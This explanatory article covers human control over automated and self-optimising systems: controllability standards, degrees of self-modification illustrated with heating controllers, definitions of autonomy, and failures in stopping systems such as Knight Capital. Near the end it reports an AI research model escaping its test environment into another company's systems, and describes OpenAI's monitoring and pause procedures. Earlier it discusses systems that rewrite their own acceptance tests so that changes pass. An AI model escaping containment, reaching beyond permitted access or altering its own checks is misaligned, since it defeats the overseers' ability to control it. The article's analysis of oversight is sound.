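# Human control over whether an automated system runs and how it decides, as systems come to optimise themselves

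## What it means to control whether a system runs and how it decides

An automated system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include a thermostat and an AI agent, which is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out long tasks by itself. People control such a system by deciding whether it runs and by setting the quantities and rules it uses to make decisions. In a simple machine, an engineer or owner sets all of these beforehand. A self-optimising system changes some of them itself to do better by some measure, so people fix fewer of them in advance or fix more general ones instead. The extent of this shift varies widely between systems.

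In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that a machine may act so fast that people understand what it is doing only when it is too late to interfere. If nobody can step in once such a machine has started, he wrote, people "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He gave the example of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

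### Operation and decision parameters

Control over operation means starting, pausing, stopping and restarting a system, and choosing which version of it runs. Unlike the other actions, choosing a different version usually changes the system's settings too. Someone who replaces the running version with an earlier one (a rollback) changes many settings at once, possibly without knowing what most of them are.

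Those settings are decision parameters, meaning any quantities or rules that shape what a system decides. One example is the target temperature on a plain household thermostat, which turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the target and off when it is warmer. The target is a pre-determined parameter because the owner sets it and the thermostat cannot change it.

Now suppose that the thermostat also learns how long the house takes to warm up, so that it can light the furnace early enough for the rooms to be warm at seven. It then has decision parameters of five kinds, running from the most specific to the most general:

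| Decision parameter | What it is | In a thermostat that learns |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and limits | Numbers that trigger or forbid an action | Aim for 20 °C at seven; never let the house fall below 5 °C |
| Learned weights | Numbers the system works out from data | Minutes the house needs to warm up on a cold morning |
| Objective | What the system tries to make as large or as small as possible, including the trade-off between aims | Discomfort plus fuel cost, with a figure for how much fuel a degree of comfort is worth |
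| Update rule | The procedure by which the system changes its own parameters in response to data | After each morning, move the estimate a tenth of the way towards the time the house really took |
| Acceptance test | The check a proposed change must pass before the changed system may run | New software must hold the temperature within 2 °C through a simulated winter week |

The update rule in the table changes an estimate of *w* minutes to *w* + 0.1 × (*m* − *w*), where *m* is the number of minutes the house really took. If the estimate is 30 minutes and the house takes 40 one morning, the new estimate is 31. The manufacturer chose the 0.1 in the rule, but nobody chose the resulting estimate of 31 minutes.

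Changing a more general parameter affects more of the system. A new objective changes which weights count as good, and a new acceptance test changes which objectives and update rules can ever take effect. Specific parameters can still impose firm limits. The 5 °C floor binds the thermostat whatever it has learned, as long as the thermostat cannot rewrite it.

Wiener had already seen programmers lose direct control of the weights in checkers programs that learned. The simplest game-playing program scored each possible move using fixed numerical weights for factors such as the value of pieces and their mobility. A learning program stopped from time to time, reviewed its past games, and chose the weighting that best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer. The programmer still had some control at a higher level, having fixed the list of factors the program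 could weigh.

The EU's AI Act makes similar distinctions. Its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, separate the data that developers use to fit a system's "learnable parameters" from the data they use to tune its "non-learnable parameters and its learning process". They also cover testing data, which is used for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. These categories correspond fairly well to learned weights, the settings and update rule around them, and an acceptance test.

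### What a system must offer before anyone can control it

Two standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, took up this question in ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification with the number TS 8200. It is guidance for the people who design and use AI systems, and it has no legal force of its own. Controllability, as ISO/IEC define it, is the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. A system has that property if it meets two conditions:

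- It can represent its state to a controller, well enough for the controller to control it.
- It can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and those instructions change its state.

The household thermostat meets the first condition through its display and the second through its buttons. An owner who cannot see the display has to press the buttons blindly, and one whose buttons are jammed can only watch. Wiener made the same point with the example of locomotor ataxia. A patient with this condition may have sound muscles but cannot sense where their limbs are, and so cannot stand any better than a paralysed patient. Likewise, a working off switch does not give a person control if they do not know when to press it.

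The specification also defines terms for who acts on the system and where. A *controller* is an authorised human or another external agent that performs a control, so another machine can be a controller. A *control point* is a part of the system's interface where a controller can act. The thermostat's control points are the power switch, the target buttons, and the radio link to a phone app. A *span of control* is the subset of control points that serves a particular purpose. For example, an owner needs the target buttons to save fuel during a holiday, but the power switch if they smell burning.

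ISO/IEC also classify the states a system can be in. A *safe state* neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any state people are uncertain about. An *out-of-control state* is an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive instructions or cannot execute feasible ones, perhaps because a communication link has failed or a component has broken. If the thermostat's radio link drops while the furnace is burning, the phone app is useless, but the system is still under control as long as the buttons on the wall work.

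Safety in this sense is separate from doing the job. In the specification's example, an AI system that evaluates credit applications blocks a loan because it has wrongly predicted the risk. The system has failed at its task but is still in a safe state. The thermostat can work exactly as specified and still be in an unsafe state, for example if someone types 35 °C by mistake in a room where a baby is asleep. Being off is not always safe either, since a furnace that stays off through a January night can leave the house with burst pipes.

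Two assumptions in this framework are harder to sustain once systems learn. The first is that designers can list the states a system may enter. ISO/IEC concede that for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, nobody can determine all the possible outputs in advance, so unidentified states can always exist. The second is that an AI system never controls itself. The specification treats a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that controls it, and counts the second as external to the first. This reasonably describes a thermostat with a power switch. For a system that can edit its own software, the separation is more of a design goal, because it holds only while the system cannot alter the control part.

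Other sources use these words differently. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) explain in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that controllability in ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, rates how likely a driver is to avert harm by reacting in time. They point out that the rating assumes an attentive driver and so cannot apply directly to vehicles that drive themselves. Safety engineers often use "controller" for whatever element makes the decisions, which would make the thermostat itself a controller. The glossary in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) follows that usage and also includes the controller's beliefs about the process, which ISO/IEC's two conditions leave out. For example, an owner who thinks the display is in Fahrenheit when it is in Celsius will choose the wrong setting, even with a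 readable display and working buttons.

### Being in control of an outcome

Controllability is a property of the machine, but a person usually cares about the result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines control as something a person has: the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. The definition deliberately excludes the sunrise, which happens anyway, and winning the lottery by playing honestly, which nobody can do reliably.

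They call whoever sets the goal (a person, a company, even a research community) an *entity*, and whatever the entity uses to reach the goal a *system*. Their running example is an office that someone wants to keep within 2 °C of 20 °C. To be in control, the entity needs four things.

1. **It can set goals and reset them.** If fuel becomes too expensive, the office manager must be able to settle for 18 °C.
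2. **Its system has a working control loop.** The system senses the temperature, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again to find out what the intervention did.
3. **The system has enough variety of response.** This is the "law of requisite variety" of the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby: a system must have the capacity to counter whatever its environment throws at it. A furnace too weak for a blizzard lacks that capacity, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Chin and colleagues add a distinction between what a system can do and what it will do. A powerful furnace with a setting that stops it from ever running at full power is, for this purpose, a weak furnace.
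4. **The goals of its parts are aligned.** A plain thermostat has only one goal, so the requirement hardly arises. It does arise in an office where one device heats towards 22 °C while another cools towards 19 °C.

The third and fourth requirements conflict. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery company and its drivers. A driver with wide discretion can get round a closed road, but can also use that discretion for ends the company doesn't share. Tight rules prevent the latter, but also prevent some useful detours. The same trade-off applies to a self-optimising system. People let it adjust its own parameters so that it can cope with conditions they did not foresee, but this freedom also allows it to drift from what they wanted.

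On this account, control is relative to a goal. Chin and colleagues write it as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which gives "yes" if system *s* can reliably achieve goal *g* and "no" otherwise. An entity is in control of *g* if it has some system available for which the answer is yes. It can therefore control one goal but not another, even when the second is a sub-goal of the first. The delivery company controls whether parcels arrive on time without controlling how the driver takes each corner, which it mostly has no need to do. People who lose control over specific parameters may still control the outcome, provided the more general parameters they hold are enough to secure it.

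This definition is much wider than the usual one. Most writers on AI use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues also count cases in which no AI gains control of anything but people become unable to get what they want, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts. The drawback of this breadth is that whoever sets the goal decides what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", so two observers can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether its owner is in control.

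The ISO/IEC conditions are narrower and easier to check, but a system can meet them even when people no longer control it in the wider sense. For example, during a blizzard, a thermostat with an undersized furnace can show its state and respond to every instruction while the house stays cold.

### Who holds which kind of control

Several parties usually hold control over the same system at once. The *user* relies on what the system does. The *operator* watches it while it runs and can intervene. The *deploying organisation* puts it to work under its own authority, the *developer* builds and trains it, and a *regulator* can forbid its use or attach conditions. Roughly in that order, the parameters they control become more general. A user turns a dial or types an instruction, a deploying organisation sets limits, a developer chooses the objective and the update rule, and a regulator may prescribe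 the acceptance test. The power to stop the system does not follow this order. Writers use the term "meaningful human control" to discuss whether any of these parties can make good use of the control they hold.

Sources use these labels differently, especially "operator". The AI Act, as published by the European Commission, uses "operator" as an umbrella term for the provider (roughly, the developer), the deployer, the importer, the distributor and others. *Actors*, an overview by the Austrian regulator RTR, notes that users and affected persons are not actors in the Act's sense. The AI company Anthropic uses "operator" more narrowly, for those who build products on its models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, names three parties whose instructions a model should give weight to: Anthropic, operators and users.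 The document plays a part in training, so writing it is a way of setting decision parameters. It also asks the model not to undermine people with proper authority who tell it to stop, so part of the control over operation in a system of this kind depends on how well the developer has set the parameters.

Even with a thermostat, a person can have one of the two kinds of control without the other. At the end of August 2022, a unit at a Colorado power plant failed during a heatwave, and the utility Xcel Energy took over the smart thermostats of about 22,000 customers, according to KOA's *Power Company Took Over Customers' Thermostats Due To Energy Emergency* (2022). The customers had joined a voluntary programme that paid them for letting the utility adjust their settings. They had always been able to override the adjustments before, but this time they could not. One resident told reporters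 the thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C), and Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* mentions complaints of indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C).

A household can always cut the power to its air conditioner at the electrical panel. Those residents could therefore still turn theirs off, but they wanted more cooling and no longer controlled the target temperature. ISO/IEC would call this a transfer of control, because one control point, the target temperature, passed from one controller to another, while the residents kept control of the power supply.

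A much larger case, from June 2026, shows both sides of the split between controlling whether a system runs and controlling how it decides. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis and calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

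The government's order determined whether customers could use the models, but set none of the parameters that govern how the models decide. Anthropic had trained both models and designed their safeguards, but could not keep them in service until the government relaxed the controls at the end of June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back online worldwide by 1 July.

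The government also had no control point in the ISO/IEC sense, neither a switch nor a command channel into the models. It instructed a company, whose staff turned the models off. A regulator can stop a system this way only if the people running it obey and can still turn it off.

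## How self-optimising a system can be, and what stays set in advance

Self-optimising systems can be sorted into five degrees by what changes while they operate: fixed rules, self-tuning of a few settings, continual learning of weights, adjustment of the system's own objectives, and rewriting of its own code, update rule or acceptance test. Only a few systems can do the last. A neural network trained on millions of examples and then frozen before deployment belongs to the lowest degree, even though nobody wrote its rules by hand.

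### The part that moves and the part that people fix

One formula covers all five degrees:

θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), data; φ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the decision parameters the system can change, and *t* counts the steps. *U* is the procedure that turns the current θ and new data into the next θ. φ (phi) is everything in that procedure that people set in advance. In the learning thermostat, θ is the estimated warm-up time, the data are each morning's measurements, and φ includes the step size of a tenth.

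Self-modification moves parts of φ into θ. Suppose the thermostat may also choose how far to move its estimate each morning. The figure of a tenth then belongs to θ, and φ contains only the rule for choosing that figure. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) allows for this in its formal definition, where parts of the function that changes θ can themselves be components of θ.

In principle this could go on until φ is empty. People would then have fixed only the starting version, θ(0), and whatever machinery carries out *U*. The starting version still shapes the first change, which shapes the second, and so on, but people can use it to control later versions only if they can predict that chain of changes.

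### What a price on discomfort decides

A heating system shows what each degree changes. Its objective is to keep this total as low as possible:

energy cost + *w* × discomfort

Discomfort is measured in degree-hours, where one degree-hour is an hour spent one degree too cold. The weight *w*, previously a number of minutes, is here the price in euros of one degree-hour.

Suppose an extra hour of heating costs €1.20 and avoids one degree-hour of cold. At *w* = €2, heating lowers the total by €0.80, so the system heats. At *w* = €0.50, heating would raise the total by €0.70, so the system stays off. The decision changes at *w* = €1.20. The thermostat may show a target of 20 °C in both cases, but whoever sets *w* decides whether the room reaches it.

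Researchers who train heating controllers write their objectives in much the same way. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) counts discomfort as zero between 20 and 26 °C and adds one unit for each degree outside that band. It weights the energy term by ω, a number between 0 and 1, and the discomfort term by 1 − ω. The weight of discomfort relative to energy is therefore (1 − ω)/ω, so raising ω from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts it to a quarter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) also uses a weight between 0 and 1.

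Sometimes the weights are defaults. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) describes a building simulator that gives comfort a weight of 0.2 and energy and carbon emissions 0.4 each, and ignores comfort while the building is empty. Anyone who trains a controller without changing these weights accepts a trade-off that someone else chose. The weights are also hard to interpret because each term has its own scale, so a weight of 0.2 doesn't mean that comfort matters half as much as energy. Despite the low weight on comfort, a controller trained with these weights produced no comfort violations.

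The same *w* can also lead to different decisions in different houses. If a house is draughty and the extra hour avoids only half a degree-hour, that hour is worth €1 at *w* = €2 and the heating stays off. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for building controllers, covers thousands of simulated environments, and one set of weights could not express the same trade-off in all of them. The benchmark therefore rescales the comfort and energy terms for each building type, using the results of a baseline controller.

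### The five degrees

| Degree | What people fix | What the system moves | What a person can still change during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed rules | All rules and numbers | Nothing | Any setting that has a control point |
| 2. Self-tuning | The objective, the form of the controller and the update rule | A few settings, such as how hard to heat for each degree of cold | The target, *w*, the speed of tuning, or whether it tunes at all |
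| 3. Continual learning | The objective, the structure of the network and the training method | Learned weights, often in very large numbers | *w*, limits on actions, whether learning continues, which saved version runs |
| 4. Adjusting objectives | Higher aims, and the range or rules within which objectives may move | The priorities between aims, such as *w* | The higher aims and the range; a direct change to *w* may not last |
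| 5. Rewriting code, update rule or acceptance test | Whatever the system cannot write to | Its own software, and perhaps the test for new versions | Parts outside its reach, which version runs, the power supply |

The entries in the last column hold only if the designers built the necessary control points. A heating system with fixed rules and no buttons gives its owner less control during operation than a learning system with a dial for *w*.

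### Fixed rules and self-tuning

A system with fixed rules can still behave differently from day to day. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional practice of aiming for 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer, and an adaptive target of 0.31 times the average outdoor temperature, plus 17.8. The adaptive target is 20.9 °C when the outdoor average is 10 °C and about 25.6 °C when it is 25 °C. The target changes with the weather, but the system never adjusts the 0.31 or the 17.8 from experience, so this is still the first degree. In the running example, an installer might assume that *w* is €2, work out a heating schedule and type it in. The machine then contains the schedule but no *w*, so changing the trade-off means typing in a new schedule.

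Self-tuning is the subject of adaptive control, a branch of engineering that began with aircraft in the 1950s. An aircraft responds differently to its controls at different speeds and heights, so no single fixed setting suits a whole flight. Slides in Lund University's *Adaptive Control* quote a 1959 account by Honeywell engineer H. Schuck of a system the company tested on an F-94C jet. The pilot's input went to a model that behaved as the engineers wanted the aircraft to behave, and the system compared the aircraft's real response with the model's.

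Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, another set of Lund slides, describe such controllers as having two loops. One is ordinary feedback, which measures the output and acts on it. The other adjusts the settings that the feedback loop uses. Their worked example starts from a process that follows

d*y*/d*t* = −*a y* + *b u*

In a house, *y* would be how much warmer the room is than the air outside, *u* the heating power, *a* how fast the house loses heat and *b* how strongly the heater acts. The engineers don't need to know *a* and *b*. They write down the response they want, called a reference model:

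d*y*ₘ/d*t* = −2*y*ₘ + 2*r*

where *r* is the target. The controller applies *u* = θ₁*r* − θ₂*y*, with two settings it can change. Putting this into the first equation shows that the house will behave like the reference model when θ₁ = 2/*b* and θ₂ = (2 − *a*)/*b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the right settings are 4 and 2.

To find them, the controller can follow a formula known as the MIT rule:

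dθ/d*t* = −γ *e* ∂*e*/∂θ

Here *e* is the gap between the real and the desired response, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. The controller adjusts each setting in the direction that shrinks the squared gap. If the heater lost half its strength, the right settings would become 8 and 4, and the controller would start adjusting towards them without human intervention. θ₁ and θ₂ make up θ in the general formula, while the reference model, γ and the form of the controller belong to φ.

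The objective can also include a trade-off. *Simulation of a generalised self-tuning regulator* describes a regulator that tunes itself to minimise the squared error plus λ times the squared control effort. λ plays the same part as *w*. The designer chooses it to set how heavily control effort counts, and the regulator computes the best action given that choice.

None of this takes much software. The self-tuning regulator, which Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark published in 1973, takes about 35 lines of code, according to another set of slides from Lund University. Analysing it is much harder. Bernhardsson and Åström recall a "brave period" in which engineers built adaptive systems and flew them before anyone had a theory of their stability, with "disasters in flight tests". They still list safety nets and guards among the things industrial adaptive systems need.

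Reading the tuned settings may not help a person much. In one of Bernhardsson and Åström's examples, the true value of a process parameter is −0.9, but the self-tuner assumes the wrong kind of model and estimates it as −0.2. The control is still the best possible, because the error in the estimate makes up for the error in the model. A person who read −0.2 as the true value would be badly misled, yet changing it to −0.9 would make the control worse. In another example, many combinations of values fit the data equally well as long as the feedback stays the same, so even good data may not reveal which is right.

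At this degree, the heating system keeps *w* at €2 and continually re-estimates what an hour of heating achieves. If the windows start to leak and the extra hour now avoids only half a degree-hour, the system stops heating in that hour. The occupants get colder although the objective has not changed.

### Learning while in operation

At the third degree, the system keeps training a model, often a neural network, on what happens while it works. ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines this as continuous learning. In the formula, θ still changes and φ still stays fixed. But a single weight in a large network usually means nothing to a person by itself, unlike θ₁ in the adaptive controller, which is how strongly the heater responds to the target. So owners can't sensibly edit the weights one at a time. They can change *w*, limit what the system does with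 its outputs, freeze the learning or go back to a saved version.

Where the learning part sits also matters. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish several roles for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program can tune an existing controller's settings, choose the controller's target temperatures, or replace the controller altogether. If it only chooses target temperatures, a conventional controller still runs underneath, and an engineer can limit which targets that controller accepts. If it replaces the controller, the engineer has to build those limits somewhere else.

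People can also influence a learning system without setting a parameter. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) describes a heating and cooling controller that learns the penalty for discomfort from occupants' adjustments. Frequent adjustments count as a sign that the system is doing badly. A person who turns up the heat is therefore both giving an instruction and, perhaps unknowingly, supplying training data. People still set β, the weight between discomfort and energy cost. In the running example, the residents' complaints would teach the system what counts as a degree-hour of discomfort, while *w* stayed at €2.

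### Systems that adjust their own objectives

For a group of engineers in Germany, self-optimisation only begins when *w* itself moves. Their definition comes from a research centre at the University of Paderborn, Collaborative Research Centre 614, which studied self-optimising machines. Dellnitz, Dumistrescu and colleagues (2014), in *The Paradigm of Self-optimization*, define the term as the "endogenous adaptation of the system's objectives" to changing conditions, meaning that the change comes from within the system. New parameters or a new structure then follow from the new objectives. According to Paderborn University's *Self-Optimization*, a self-optimising system must continuously carry out three steps:

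1. Analyse the current situation.
2. Determine its objectives.
3. Adjust its behaviour.

A merely adaptive controller carries out steps 1 and 3 but skips step 2. It measures how the house responds and retunes itself, always for the same objective. Paderborn University objects to manufacturers selling such products as self-optimising, and to even researchers misusing the word for systems that simply start from an optimal configuration. Ordinary engineering usage is much looser. Makers of industrial controllers call automatic tuning self-optimisation, and in mobile networks the word covers continuously adjusting settings to traffic.

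The strict definition picks out an important change, because the owner can no longer rely on *w* staying at €2. But it gives odd results as a general measure of how much a system changes itself. A program that switches *w* between two permitted values according to the weather would count as self-optimising, while a network that rewrites millions of weights every night for a fixed objective would not.

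People also set more of these systems in advance than the definition suggests. In *Architecture and Design Methodology of Self-Optimizing Mechatronic Systems*, Gausemeier and Kahl explain that a system derives the internal objectives it pursues at a given moment from external objectives, which come from users or other systems, and inherent objectives, which reflect the machine's purpose. Their main example is the RailCab, a small driverless rail vehicle that ran on a test track at a scale of 1:2.5. Its internal objectives include low energy use, comfort and low noise. A system can choose objectives from a finite list, gradually shift the weight between them, or generate new ones. Choosing from a list is the easiest of these for people to check in advance, because they can review every entry.

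The Paderborn architecture also prevents the optimising part from acting directly on the machinery. The lowest layer, the controller, operates the machine. A middle layer supervises the controller and can change its settings or switch its configuration, but cannot directly control the motors and valves. The top layer learns and plans, and its changes have to pass through the middle layer. Designers could use such a middle layer to block bad changes, although they would have to write the rules for this themselves.

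Meyer and Sextro's *Closed-loop Control System for the Reliability of Intelligent Mechatronic Systems* shows how narrow the freedom can be. Their simulated car clutch changes the balance between low wear and passenger comfort as it ages. A quick engagement wears the plates less but jolts the passengers, and a slow one does the opposite. Before the clutch runs, a computer works out 84 compromises, from an engagement lasting 2.64 seconds to one lasting 9.96 seconds. During operation, the system picks one of these or blends two neighbouring ones. It chooses by comparing its remaining life with a schedule based on a target lifetime. The clutch therefore adjusts the equivalent of *w*, but only to meet that target, which its owner chose and can still change.

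Suppose the heating system can now lower *w* when energy is expensive or the rooms are empty, within a range of €0.50 to €3 that the manufacturer set. One afternoon it lowers *w* from €2 to €0.50 and skips the extra hour of heating. A resident can set *w* back to €2, but the system may lower it again the next day. Raising the minimum to €1.50 works better, because every permitted value is then higher than the €1.20 that the hour costs.

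It isn't always obvious whether a system has changed its objective. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares controllers that use a fixed *w*, ranging from 0.02 to 2, with controllers that must meet comfort limits at every step. In the second kind, the program automatically adjusts a multiplier on discomfort, which rose to its maximum allowed value of 100. The multiplier only enforced the comfort limits, which stayed as people had set them, even though the shift in weight between comfort and energy looks like a changed objective in the Paderborn sense.

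### Systems that rewrite their code, update rule or acceptance test

At the fifth degree, the system can change the procedure that changes it. Suppose the heating system writes a new version of its software that moves the warm-up estimate halfway towards each measurement instead of a tenth of the way, so that one 40-minute warm-up raises the estimate from 30 minutes to 35. The new version must first pass the manufacturer's acceptance test, the simulated winter week with its limit of 2 °C. As long as the system cannot edit that test, it can change a great deal without the house getting much colder than the manufacturer intended, at least in weather like that of the simulated week.

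If θ also includes the test, this protection is lost. A version that loosened the limit to 5 °C could pass its own test, and a room at 15 °C would count as a success. People would then depend on controls the software cannot affect, such as the power switch or a separate device that turns the heating on at 5 °C.

Most self-improvement in current AI research is more limited than this. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) counts an agent as self-evolving if it uses its own experience to change its parameters, context, tools or architecture so that it does better later. Context includes the text an agent works from, so an agent that only keeps notes for its next task could qualify. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) separates changes to a model's weights from changes to the prompts, memory and tools around it (the scaffolding). *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds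 the environment and, most importantly for the fifth degree, the "improver", which produces the improvements.

Agents that edit their own code already exist, but many of them follow an improvement procedure that people wrote and the agent cannot alter. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports the criticism that this makes them rigid where they most need flexibility. The survey also covers newer systems that change the measure of success, for example by strengthening the criteria that judge their outputs or by developing agents and their evaluators together. One reason to do this is that a fixed test may stop being informative once the system does well on it. But a fixed test gives people a stable basis for control, and a changing test does so only if they can tell that it is improving by their standards. Some rules and standards therefore limit what a system may change about itself.

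### Goals from inside or outside: the word "autonomous"

The definition of autonomy in ISO/IEC 22989 is about as strict as the Paderborn definition of self-optimisation. Under the standard, a system is *autonomous* if it can modify its goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system subject to any of these is *heteronomous*. One that works without human intervention under specified conditions is merely *automated*.

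In other definitions, the goal is set in advance. bidt, a Bavarian research institute, compares the ISO/IEC definition with two of these in its glossary entry *Autonomous systems*. acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, defines an autonomous system as one that reaches a predetermined goal independently and adapts to the situation, without detailed programming. In a framework for unmanned vehicles from the US standards institute NIST, human operators or another system assign the goals. bidt concludes that the ISO/IEC definition contradicts such definitions, and asks how far a machine that people built for a purpose could have a goal of its own.

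*Autonomous Systems* (2018) falls in between. It describes an autonomous agent as one that achieves a set of goals by its own means, which includes choosing which of the possible goals suits the situation. This resembles choosing from a finite list in the Paderborn scheme.

The self-tuning heating system could count as autonomous under acatech's definition, since it pursues a given objective and adapts by itself, but under ISO/IEC's it is automated and heteronomous. Even the version that moves *w* between €0.50 and €3 arguably stays heteronomous, because the manufacturer's range constrains it from outside. To be autonomous in the ISO/IEC sense, it would have to be able to leave that range or take on another job, such as running the ventilation, with nobody overseeing the change, and very few products would qualify. The ISO/IEC standard also defines an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined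 objectives", which is hard to reconcile with full autonomy unless people still set a higher goal and the system changes only the goals below it.

You can't tell from the word "autonomous" on a product who sets *w*. The loose definitions are more useful for describing how little attention a machine needs in daily use, while the ISO/IEC definition is better for asking whether people still choose its purpose.

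### Fewer fixed parameters, or more general ones

One of two common descriptions is that people set fewer parameters in advance as systems become more self-optimising. This is true of a single system when somebody gives it more freedom, because every parameter that moves into θ leaves φ. If the heating system is now allowed to change *w*, one fewer number is fixed in advance by its owner.

A system that optimises more of its own behaviour often has more numbers fixed in advance than a simpler system. A plain household thermostat has one target temperature. The adaptive controller above changes two settings itself, but its designers had to fix the two numbers of the reference model, the speed γ, and the form of the controller. Learning systems need still more. The reward in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* alone contains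 five chosen numbers: ω, two scaling constants, and the two ends of the comfort band. For the training run in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, people also had to choose how much past experience to store (50,000 steps), how many examples to use at once (256), and how many updates to make per round (200). People may fix more numbers than before, even as the share they fix of all the numbers that shape a decision falls close to zero.

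The other description, that the fixed parameters become more general, mostly fits the heating system. People first fix a temperature, then *w*, then a range for *w*, and finally a test for new software. This also explains why people can fix a smaller share of the parameters without losing influence, because a single change to *w* can alter what the system does in every hour of the winter. But a general parameter determines less firmly what the system does in any particular hour, so the owner of the draughty house has to predict how the system will apply it.

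But people sometimes fix something specific and leave a more general choice to the system. In the comfort experiment, they set the temperature limits and let the program decide how to balance comfort against energy. The same can happen with AI agents. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) ranks changes by how deep they go into an agent, from its tools and memory, to the code that organises its work, to the weights of its model. An agent that changes at the second level can restructure its own workflow while the weights, which are far more specific, stay as the developer left them.

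The second description is therefore better for most systems, provided it isn't taken to mean that specific limits are obsolete. If a family mainly wants the baby's room never to fall below 16 °C, a separate device that enforces that minimum will serve them better than any choice of *w*.

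## How a running system is stopped, paused or taken over

A stop begins when a person or a monitoring program detects a problem. An entitled person then decides to stop the system, the command reaches every running copy, and the system enters a safe state. Afterwards somebody decides whether it may start again. Any of these steps can fail:

1. Detection fails if the monitor doesn't cover the part that goes wrong, or if it raises an alert that nobody reads.
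2. The decision comes too late if the people who see the alert don't know whether they may act on it, or if they wait until they are certain.
3. The command doesn't arrive if a link is down, if the software has no stop function, or if a copy is running on a machine that everyone has forgotten.
4. The system may have no safe state within reach. A car that stops dead in the fast lane of a motorway has obeyed the command, but its passengers are in more danger than before.
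5. The restart brings the fault back if people resume without having found the cause.

If a faulty system does harm at a steady rate *r*, the harm it does before it stops is

*r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃)

where *t*₁ is the time people or monitors take to detect the problem, *t*₂ the time people take to decide, and *t*₃ the time the command takes to work. A better switch shortens only *t*₃, so it helps little if people need an hour to notice the problem.

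### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost about $460 million because it could not stop its trading software quickly enough. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out the details in an order against the firm in October 2013.

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In late July the firm installed new code on the software's eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a marker in incoming orders that had once switched on an old function. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003 but had never deleted it, so the marker switched it on again on the eighth server. The function should have stopped sending small orders once they added up to the customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and had not retested the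 function afterwards, so the server kept buying and selling regardless of how much it had already traded. The software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Nearly every step in stopping the system went wrong. Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The firm had no procedure for such an emergency, so its engineers searched for the cause while the software kept trading. They made things worse when they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, because those servers still held the old function and incoming orders now switched it on there too.

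When the trading stopped, Knight was not in a safe state. It held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. The loss came from these positions.

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, even a halt that took effect 35 seconds after the command would have cost about $6 million. The software's speed alone was enough to keep people from stopping it in time. It did not optimise itself, since people had fixed all its rules, and nothing in its design favoured avoiding a stop, as may be the case with some learning systems.

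### OpenAI's pause and its 35-second halt

OpenAI tightened its stopping procedures after one of its research models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. In August it described the new arrangements in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to produce their output.

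If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Deciding in advance to pause when nobody is sure removes one common reason for delay, though a fast system can still do a lot in 30 minutes.

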